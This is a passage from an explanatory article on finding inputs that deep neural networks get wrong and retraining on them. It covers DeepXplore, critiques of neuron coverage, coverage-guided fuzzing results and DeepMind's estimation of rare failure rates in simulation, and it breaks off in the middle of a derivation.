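# Retraining Deep Networks on the Inputs They Get Wrong: Finding Rare Failures and Validating Learned Systems

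## Why a learned model is tested and repaired differently from written software

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure fits to data. People use these networks for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising pedestrians in images from a car's cameras, detecting malware and reading medical images. When conventional software written as explicit instructions gives a wrong answer, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction and change it. Because a network contains no such instruction, its developers usually collect inputs on which it gives wrong or unsafe outputs, label them with the correct answers, add them to the training data and retrain the network.

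Researchers call such inputs error-inducing, failure-inducing or error-triggering. The second round of training is called retraining, or fine-tuning when it starts from the network's existing weights. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists a continuing cycle of data collection and retraining as a requirement for safety-critical systems that will encounter new kinds of objects and events after release. Showing that the retrained system is safe enough to use is usually harder than checking whether retraining removed a failure.

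### How training on an average leaves rare errors in place

A deep network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier whose early layers respond to edges and colours and whose later layers respond to noses, eyes, wheels and headlights. Developers don't write these stages themselves and influence them only indirectly, through the training data, the choice of input features and the architecture.

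Training sets the weights. Suppose there are N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and write f_w(x) for the network's output when its weights are w. A loss function ℓ turns each output into a number, close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training looks for weights that make the average of these numbers small:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ ℓ(f_w(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_w(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_w(x_N), y_N) ]

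The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how L would change if each weight moved a little, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

Much of the trouble with rare failures comes from averaging over all N examples. Suppose one input in every 10,000 shows a pedestrian mostly hidden behind an umbrella. A training set of 60,000 images will contain about six examples. Failing on every such input lowers a network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, for example from 99.00% to 98.99%. A test set of 10,000 images would contain one such image on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none.

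The six umbrella images also add little to the average loss. The loss ℓ is often minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose that probability is 0.99 on each ordinary image and 0.01 on each umbrella image. The losses are then about 0.01 and 4.6. Each umbrella image has more than 450 times the loss of an ordinary one, but the six together contribute only about 4% of the average.

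Now the developers collect 600 more umbrella images, label them correctly and add them. Before any retraining, with the weights exactly as they were, the sums look like this:

| | Original 60,000 images | After adding 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella images | 6 (0.01%) | 606 (1%) |
| Their contribution to the average loss | 0.0005 | 0.0461 |
| Contribution of all other images | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Average loss | 0.0105 | 0.0560 |

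Added examples repair a network only by increasing the share of the average loss that training can remove by correcting errors on such inputs. Correcting the network's errors on the umbrella images could now remove up to 82% of the average loss, compared with 4% before.

Retraining on the enlarged set can make the network worse on ordinary inputs. Umbrella images make up 1% of that set but only one in 10,000 inputs on the road, so training can lower L by getting them right and a few more ordinary images wrong. If accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.02 percentage points, the network would make more errors in use than it did before the repair.

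Developers could reach the same balance without new pictures by counting each of the original six 101 times. The National Academies mention cost-sensitive training methods that work similarly. But the training set would still contain only those six umbrellas, without the variety of colours, angles and lighting that 600 new pictures would add.

### The argument for automatic search and retraining

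The case for building development around error-inducing inputs runs as follows.

1. For many tasks that people give to deep networks, nobody can write a complete specification of correct behaviour.
2. A network can fail on every instance of a rare situation and still have high average accuracy.
3. In safety-critical use, those rare failures matter most.
4. People cannot find enough of them by hand.
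5. Developers change what a network does through its training data.
6. Therefore developers must search for failures automatically and retrain the network on what the search finds.

The umbrella arithmetic establishes the second premise. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) address the first in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, where they ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules only partly capture a human category like "pedestrian", and people also need examples to convey it. They argue that a training set does not serve as a full specification, because a specification covers every possible input, of which there may be infinitely many, while a training set lists a finite number of cases that may not represent the rest.

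The third premise needs a qualification. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, hold that worst-case performance matters more than average performance wherever failure may kill or injure. But rarity alone doesn't make a failure dangerous. A photo-sorting program that mistakes a clown for a car harms nobody. A failure matters in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the harm it does. Rare failures therefore account for most of the total harm only when developers have already removed the frequent ones, or when rarer failures tend to be more dangerous, as is often true in driving. Salay and Czarnecki point out that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because such cases are often rare among the inputs.

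A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^1888 forms. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many meaningful images to inspect by hand. According to Pei and colleagues, the standard practice in 2017 was to gather and label as much real data as possible, which could cover at most a tiny fraction of the unusual cases. Labelling is also expensive. Even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

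Automatic search does not remove that last difficulty, because even if a program proposes a million images, something must still determine which of the network's outputs are wrong. Testers call whatever makes this judgement a test oracle, and it may be a person, a rule, a simulator or a set of other models. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) regard the lack of a good oracle as especially troublesome for learned systems, since developers build them to answer questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. So premise four supports automation only where an oracle costs less than a human labeller and is accurate enough to trust.

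The fifth premise is the weakest because developers can also alter the loss function, enlarge the network or put a separate check around it. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, describes an onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks them. The premises therefore support automatic search more firmly than they support retraining. But a check on the planned path cannot make a network recognise a pedestrian it has missed. For errors of that kind, developers have few alternatives to retraining besides adding another sensor.

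Developers therefore repair a learned model in a loop. They search for inputs on which the current model fails, get the correct outputs from an oracle, and retrain on the old data and the new examples together. They then test the result and search again, because the new weights may fail in new places. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an industrial version. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the records of autonomous trips. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains on it. The company tests the improved driving system in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes, and releases it only after a separate safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

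### Repairing a program and repairing a network

Debugging conventional software has the same outline, and it is worth seeing where the two procedures part.

A written program either meets its specification or does not, so a single wrong output proves it has a fault. Developers of a learned model set a target such as 99% accuracy and expect some errors from the start. One unexpected output therefore does not necessarily indicate a bug, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) notes.

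Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much the missing specification limits verification and testing. They reviewed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and weighted the verification and testing methods by how strongly the standard recommends each. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained usable, even assuming engineers could read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods did. A deep network for recognising pedestrians has neither a specification nor a readable implementation.

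After a test finds a failure, the next task is to find its cause. For written code, both the diagnosis and the repair can be automated, in steps that each refer to a place in the source code. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, now passes the details of a crash and the surrounding source code to an AI agent called CodeMender. The agent traces the root cause and writes a patch. The pipeline then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests.

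Engineers have no single place to look for the cause of a network's error. The cause may lie in the data, the training code or the underlying software library, and Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy typically results from several of these in combination. Engineers cannot read the weights as they would source code. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review that also drew on workshops with Swedish car-industry experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) report that a leading network has hundreds of millions of weights and conclude that source-code review does not carry over to networks.

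The repairs also differ in how much of the system they affect. A patch typically changes a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Retraining can shift every weight in the network, and the output for every input depends on those weights, so retraining on the 600 umbrella images may change the output for a picture of an empty street. A programmer can read which parts of a program call the altered function and reason about what else might change. Developers of a network have no such code to read, so they mostly have to measure the side effects after retraining.

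Finally, test coverage loses its usual meaning for a network. In a written program, code coverage is the share of instructions that the tests have executed, and a low figure indicates that whole branches remain untested. Pei and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. A network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, and its weights determine how it distinguishes one picture from another. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting the neurons that a test activates instead of the instructions it executes.

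### How far the contrast holds

Conventional software is harder to test than this comparison suggests, because it can also fail on rare inputs. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the error. Testers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of unexpected inputs. According to Kilian and Ingram, the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

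High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will find the bugs in written software either. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had executed the vulnerable line five million times without catching the flaw.

Fixes to written code can go wrong too, and even a local change to the text can affect how the rest of the program behaves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do to a safety-critical program. They cite evidence that some large systems, after a very long history of repairs, reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

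There is also a limit to what testing can prove. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long testing would take for a typical aviation requirement, a probability of failure of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With ten copies running at once, the wait would be about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 it would be 114 years.

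Repairing a program after each failure and projecting the improvement forward can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the probability of failure per input from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. They fitted a trend to each program and generously assumed that it would continue until the program reached the target. Even so, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

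Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by another route. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other reason to trust it. On their analysis, the probability that it survives a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and the same odds for a billion hours require first observing a billion hours without failure. Strong prior evidence would reduce the observation needed, but the authors found none strong enough for complex software.

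Debugging slows down because the faults that show themselves often tend to be found and removed first, leaving rarer ones. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that in 2010 the drafters of IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, still judged extreme reliability very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

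These results concern extreme reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support modest ones. Their example is robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine might already reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. Showing that a network fails less often than a fallible person is far easier than showing that it meets the aviation figure.

Rare failures, the need for automatic search, regressions (cases that worked before an update and fail after it) and the limits of testing all occur in written software too, so on these points learned models differ only in degree. The difference in kind is in how developers get from a failure to its repair. A program contains statements that a programmer can read, change and reason about, however imperfectly. In a learned model, developers can't find a group of weights that they can read as a rule about umbrellas,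 so they have to change the data and see what happens. The lack of readable rules also makes code coverage meaningless for these models.

The missing specification is due more to the task than to the technology. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack one, and Salay and Czarnecki observe that developers turned to machine learning partly because perception is hard to specify.

In one respect, learned models are easier to test than written software. Most deep networks compute differentiable functions, so a search program can calculate which small changes to an image will push the network towards an error, as Pei and colleagues do. Digital systems generally change behaviour abruptly, which is why Littlewood and Strigini reject any argument from one tested input to its neighbours. If a written program fails only when its input is the value deadbeef, a search has no comparable gradient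 to follow towards that value.

### Retraining is a repair, and validation needs other evidence

Engineers verify a safety-critical system by establishing that it meets its specification. They validate it by establishing that it is fit for its real purpose or, in the National Academies' phrasing, that the developers built the right system. (Machine-learning researchers use "validation data" differently, to mean the examples with which they tune the settings of a training run.) When a pedestrian detector has no complete specification, engineers have little to verify it against and must rely mostly on validation.

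Kuwajima and colleagues propose restoring some of the missing structure by treating the test data as the requirement. Developers would first decide what share of the test images should show night or rain, and what error rates they will tolerate in each condition. They would then design the training data to meet those figures by repeatedly finding the model's weak points and collecting examples of them. The proposal depends on developers listing the right conditions, because if nobody thinks of umbrellas, the test data will contain almost no images of them.

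Retraining a network does not validate it. If the retrained network labels the 600 umbrella images correctly, its developers know only that it can fit those images. To find out whether they have repaired the failure, they need to test the network on other umbrella images that they kept out of training. An ordinary test set of 10,000 images can't show this because it contains about one such image, but they still need it to catch regressions. They also have to repeat the search for failures, because the earlier search found the weak points of the old weights.

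A search for failures can show that they exist, but it can't establish the failure rate, even if it finds none. The failure rate is the probability of failure on inputs as they occur in real use, and a search deliberately selects inputs differently. Estimating the rate requires a representative sample, which must be larger when failures are rarer.

Each repair also weakens the evidence gathered before it. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure arise from it. They had small changes to written code in mind, and their point applies more strongly to a change that may affect every weight. Waymo kept retraining its driver while accumulating 200 million driverless miles, so those miles come from a succession of versions. They are evidence for the newest version only to the extent that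 other tests show it is no worse than its predecessors. Consistent with this, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that each safety-relevant software update goes through the same kind of analysis as the original release, against twelve acceptance criteria.

The people or programs that judge the repaired model should also be independent of those that produced it. The National Academies recommend that a separate team set its own data requirements for the tests. Waymo similarly says that without its Critic, the driver might end up "grading its own homework". But according to the company's 2025 account, it adapts the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, a large general model.

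Experience with written software suggests caution about such arrangements. In an experiment recounted by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone who attempts them. Models with a common ancestor have more in common than those programs did. If the driver and the Critic misread a scene in the same way, the event never enters the training data, and only a rider's complaint, a crash report or a separately collected test set will reveal it.

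## DeepXplore: searching for errors automatically and retraining on them

In 2017 Pei and colleagues, at Columbia and Lehigh universities, built DeepXplore, a program that automatically finds inputs that neural networks get wrong and labels them. It alters ordinary inputs until several networks disagree about them, then labels the altered inputs by majority vote so that developers can retrain on them.

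Pei and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling by hand and to reach more of the unusual cases that ordinary tests miss. Some car developers already generated scenes in simulation, but they chose the scenes without using any information about the network. Researchers also knew how to fool a network with an adversarial image, which differs from an ordinary picture by changes too small for a person to notice. Such an image keeps its original label, but after any larger change somebody had to check that the label was still right. Pei and colleagues wanted to make visible changes, such as darkening the road or adding dirt to the lens, without that check.

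Pei and colleagues cite two road accidents involving situations that, they say, were missing from the companies' test sets. A Google self-driving car hit a bus after wrongly predicting, under a rare set of conditions, that the bus would yield. A Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a white trailer that its system had failed to recognise against a bright sky. The Tesla accident suits their argument better than the bus accident does, since lighting is one of the things DeepXplore varies. The Google car's error concerned what another driver would do next, and the driving tests in the paper alter single images.

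### How the search works

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same task. Software testers had long used differential testing, in which they run several programs that do the same job, such as C compilers, on the same input and investigate any difference in their outputs. Pei and colleagues applied this method to neural networks. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore therefore uses disagreement as its test oracle, which requires neither labels nor a specification.

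The search also tries to activate as many neurons as possible. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs is

NC = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons in the network)

DeepXplore combines both aims because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding versions of one error, while a search for coverage alone may find no errors.

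1. Take an unlabelled input x, called a seed, that all the networks put in the same class c.
2. Pick one network j at random. The search will try to move this network away from class c.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and calculate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the objective below.
4. Discard any changes that would make the input unrealistic, and move the input a small step in the direction that remains.
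5. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the input and record which neurons it activated. If not, go back to step 3.
6. Move to the next seed, and stop when coverage reaches a chosen target.

Write F_k(x)[c] for the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) for the output of neuron n. The search tries to make this quantity large:

objective(x) = (sum of F_k(x)[c] over every network k except j) − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

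The sum is large while the other networks still predict the original class c. Subtracting F_j(x)[c] rewards changes that move network j's prediction away from c, and λ₁ sets the strength of this reward. The last term rewards activating the unused neuron, and λ₂ sets the weight of this term. For images, DeepXplore used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1.

DeepXplore uses gradient ascent to change the input while holding fixed the weights that training would adjust. This takes far less computation than training. For VGG-16, a well-known photograph classifier, one prediction and gradient calculation took about 120 milliseconds, while training could take seven days on the same graphics processor, enough time for about five million such calculations.

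Three rules keep altered images plausible. The first allows the search only to brighten or darken the whole image uniformly. The second confines changes to a single rectangle, as if something blocked part of the lens, and the third adds several tiny black patches to imitate dirt. For Android apps, the search may add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but may not delete any, so the app keeps working.

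Pei and colleagues illustrate the search with two networks, A and B, that classify pictures as cars or faces. The search starts with a photograph of a red car, which both networks classify as a car. In their simplified diagram, the photograph activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 0.625. Suppose that both networks give "car" a probability of 0.95, the search is trying to change B's answer, and B's neuron for noses has an output of zero. The objective is then 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0. Suppose that after some steps A gives "car" 0.80, B gives it 0.30, and the nose neuron's output is 0.6. The objective is now 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56. B gives "face" a probability of 0.70, so the networks disagree and DeepXplore saves the picture. Coverage of B has risen to six of eight neurons.

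If the picture still shows a car, B is wrong. If the changes have made it look like a face, A is wrong, and if it no longer looks like either, there is no right answer. Comparing two networks doesn't show which case applies. With three or more, DeepXplore assumes that the majority is right.

### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore tests 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, road scenes with steering angles, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seeds each time, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. The paper reports finding about one error-inducing input per second on average on a laptop, although the first one for the Android networks took roughly six to eight seconds. In one road scene, a driving network correctly turned left but then turned right, towards the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

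A single random input achieved full code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons in most of the networks. Ten random inputs activated at most 34% of any network's neurons, and only 0.3% to 1.5% in the photograph classifiers. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish between test sets that all have full code coverage, but these results don't show whether that helps find errors.

### Retraining on 100 digits

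Pei and colleagues tested retraining on three small networks, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added 100 error-inducing images from DeepXplore, labeled by majority vote, to the dataset's 60,000 training images and retrained the networks for five epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly selected images or adversarial images instead. DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1 to 3% more than either alternative.

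That range is hard to interpret. The networks already classified 98.33% to 98.96% of MNIST's test digits correctly, so none could gain more than 1.67 percentage points on that set. A 3-point lead is possible only if retraining started from a lower accuracy or the rival images made the networks less accurate.

The test, which DeepXplore calls preliminary evidence, suggests at most that 100 images chosen because networks disagreed on them can improve a tiny digit-recognition network more than 100 chosen in other ways. It doesn't show that retraining repaired the errors, which would require testing the networks on error-inducing images they had not trained on. DeepXplore also did not count the digits that a network read correctly before retraining and incorrectly afterwards, or repeat the search on the retrained networks.

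A second experiment used the search to trace an error back to the training data. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the nines in MNIST as ones and trained a network on the altered data. DeepXplore then generated images that this network classified as ones and a properly trained network classified as nines. The researchers looked for the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The repair in this case would be to correct or delete bad examples instead of adding new ones.

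### Shared errors and unrealistic images

DeepXplore cannot find an error that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the networks Pei and colleagues tested were not very independent. The three digit readers came from one family of designs, the three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design, and each trio was trained on a single dataset. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program also gives reason to doubt that shared errors are unlikely.

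Majority voting can also spread an error from one network to another. The seeds have no labels, so class c is only the class the networks agree on. Suppose two of three networks miss a pedestrian behind an umbrella and the third detects her. The vote labels the road empty, and retraining on that label teaches the third network to miss her too.

The altered images may also be meaningless. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran the published code of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, a related tool for driving networks. Many of the resulting images were completely white driving scenes that kept their original labels. DeepXplore's lighting rule allows this because repeated brightening eventually takes every pixel to its maximum. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a completely white image, so a disagreement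 between networks about one is not evidence of how well either drives.

Generative models can produce more realistic images. They learn to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture resembling their training data. A small change to the vector can alter the pose, style or colour of the whole object. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three types of generative model: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. For each model and task, they generated 100 starting pictures and discarded those the classifier already got wrong. A search then mutated and recombined the latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, keeping those that brought the classifier closest to a mistake.

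The researchers recruited 364 people to say what the misclassified pictures showed. Two people judged each picture, and it counted as valid only if both thought it belonged to the task at all. These are some of the results for the larger of two search step sizes:

| Task and generative model | Misclassified pictures | Valid | Valid and still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, variational autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
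| Handwritten digits, diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers, diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles, diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Photographs of pizza, diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only the last column contains clear classifier errors. If a picture of a 3 has been changed into a picture of an 8, the classifier is right to label it "8". A developer retraining on all 95 house numbers with their original labels could rely on only four of those labels, compared with 63 of 73 for pizza. The method's value therefore depends heavily on how well the generative model suits the task.

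### Whether neuron coverage helps

Many later researchers adopted neuron coverage, but several studies found it a poor guide to errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network rather than from high coverage. DeepXplore's own results fit this explanation. In three trials on digits, adding the coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point, but the number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the altered images differed more from their seeds, which they took as a sign of more varied errors. But a larger change in the pixels may not expose a different weakness, and grouping errors by cause requires other methods.

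Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure more directly. They modified two standard attack algorithms to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the number of errors found for each combination of eight networks, two algorithms and four activation thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. As the researchers put more weight on activating neurons, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

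Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the networks' answers less varied. In one test set with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to label 45% of the images as eights. Eights activate more neurons than other digits, so a search can raise coverage by making images look like eights.

A simpler objection is that neuron coverage counts neurons individually and doesn't measure which combinations have been tested. If a network has one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs, a single picture containing both gives full coverage, yet the network may still fail on a stop sign with no vehicle nearby. If neurons are either on or off, n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and full coverage can leave nearly all of them untested.

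Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, and there is some evidence that it leads to errors that other searches miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-driven search was less effective than search guided by the gradient of the network's loss, but that retraining on the errors from the gradient search did not fix those found by the coverage-driven search. A developer who retrains on errors found by one search method therefore can't assume that the network will handle those another would find.

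Researchers have proposed about a dozen replacements for neuron coverage, which are also disputed. One from 2023, Neural Coverage, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

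### Coverage-guided search in 2026

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared 84 ways of running a coverage-guided search, combining seven coverage measures with three rules for choosing seeds on four image datasets. Their search needs only one network. It starts from test images that the network classifies correctly, adds effects such as fog, rain, blur or a change in brightness, and counts any new wrong answer as an error. This assumes that the effects don't change the correct label, for example that fog does not turn one traffic sign into another. They did not use the usual strict limits on how far pixels may change, because real fog alters the whole picture. The labels are therefore only as reliable as that assumption.

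The choice of coverage measure made little difference to the retraining results but greatly affected the running time. A run took about two hours on average with the fastest measure, which tracks how far images lie from the centre of their class in the network's final layer. Plain neuron coverage took almost nine times as long. The slowest measure, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,500 sections, took more than two days.

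After retraining, the authors tested each network on errors that searches with other coverage measures had found, and on the original test images:

| Dataset | Accuracy on held-out errors before retraining | After retraining | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.7% | 89.4% | less than 1 point |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.1% | 68.6% | less than 1 point |
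| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.1% | 77.9% | down 2.0 to 3.1 points |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.4% | 85.4% | up about 3.6 points |

Accuracy on the held-out errors rose by an average of 77.5 points. It started near zero because the searches had selected images that the networks got wrong. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.37 points, which Vekariya and colleagues describe as near-zero change.

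That description is too generous for traffic signs. The original network was 99.69% accurate, so it misread about 39 of the 12,631 test signs. Retraining lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 3.1 points, so the retrained networks misread about 290 to 430. If every misreading does equal harm, retraining reduces total harm only when images like the held-out errors make up more than about 3 to 4% of what the car's camera records. They might in a foggy region, but on most roads the retrained network would make more mistakes than the original.

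The rule for choosing seeds, the starting pictures to be altered, mattered much more than the coverage measure. An older rule, from the tool TensorFuzz, kept altering the same few pictures and produced errors from only 7% of the available seeds. Networks retrained on those errors lost 21 points of ordinary accuracy on average, and 43 points on CIFAR-100. The paper's own rule normally stops altering a seed after about 100 attempts. It produced errors from 78% of the seeds, and retraining on them left average ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

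These checks on ordinary accuracy are not fully independent of the retraining, because the seeds were test images that the network already classified correctly. Retraining therefore used altered copies of many of the images on which accuracy could have dropped, so the figures probably understate how much it would reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images. The gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing, because it must come from test images that the network had previously misclassified, and none of those were used as seeds.

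The held-out errors have a similar weakness, because they came from the same pool of test pictures and the same set of artificial effects as the images used for retraining. The 77.5-point gain shows that the networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar pictures and effects. Photographs of different signs taken in real fog would be a harder test.

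## Simulated driving and walking: finding failures too rare for random testing

The searches described so far find errors but don't show how often those errors would occur in use. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked on both finding failures and estimating how often they occur. They trained a neural network to predict when another learned system would fail, used its predictions to choose tests, and then corrected the measured failure rate to account for how the tests were chosen.

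The experiments used two kinds of agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. One drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS, and the other keeps a simulated human body on its feet. Both learned by trial and error with a numerical reward, which is called reinforcement learning. Each trial, or episode, starts with a random track shape for the car or a random standing pose for the humanoid. The car fails when it hits a wall, and the humanoid fails when its head drops below 0.7 metres. The simulator detects both events, so the tests need neither human labels nor DeepXplore's majority vote. The search also picks only starting conditions that could come up at random, so it can't produce anything like DeepXplore's all-white roads.

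### How many failure-free trials a safety claim needs

Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Releasing the car is then worthwhile only if it fails less than once per 100 million miles. The company needs to know how many miles of failure-free driving would show this.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

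(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The company therefore needs about 300 million failure-free miles. Uesato and colleagues give 100 million as the minimum, but a car exactly at the threshold would have a 37% chance of driving that far without failing.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research institute, made the same calculation using the death rate for human drivers. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

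Testing takes the fewest miles when the cars have no fatal crashes. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. More common events are much easier to test for. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, and the fleet could show that it matches that rate with two months of injury-free driving.

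These figures, like Littlewood and Strigini's formula, leave out any earlier reasons for confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that nobody would develop a car without such reasons, but conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove even when testers take those reasons into account.

Simulation makes each trial easier to run, but the 3/n rule still applies. The typical humanoid agent trained for just under 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who ran as many random episodes as the agent had trained on would still have more than a 5% chance of seeing no fall. Finding a fall by random testing took 77 hours of computing on average. A person who spent ten seconds judging each episode would need about 300 hours. Choosing the poses by hand would help only if the tester could recognise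 the dangerous ones in a pool of 60 million.

### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues wanted a failure probability predictor, a function f(x) that gives the probability that the agent will fail from starting condition x. Evaluating f takes far less time than running the agent, so a tester could screen thousands of conditions with f and run the agent only from those where it is most likely to fail.

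Running the finished agent many times and recording which starts lead to failure would yield too few failures to train such a predictor. For the humanoid, 300,000 episodes would contain about three falls. The researchers instead used records from the agent's own training, which already existed and included earlier versions that had failed much more often. They discarded the beginning of training, when the agent failed constantly, and kept the last 200,000 humanoid episodes and the last 150,000 driving episodes. The predictor also received θ, a description of how far training had progressed for the version that produced each episode and, where relevant, how much random noise the researchers had added to its actions.

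A simplified case explains why this can work. Suppose the true failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

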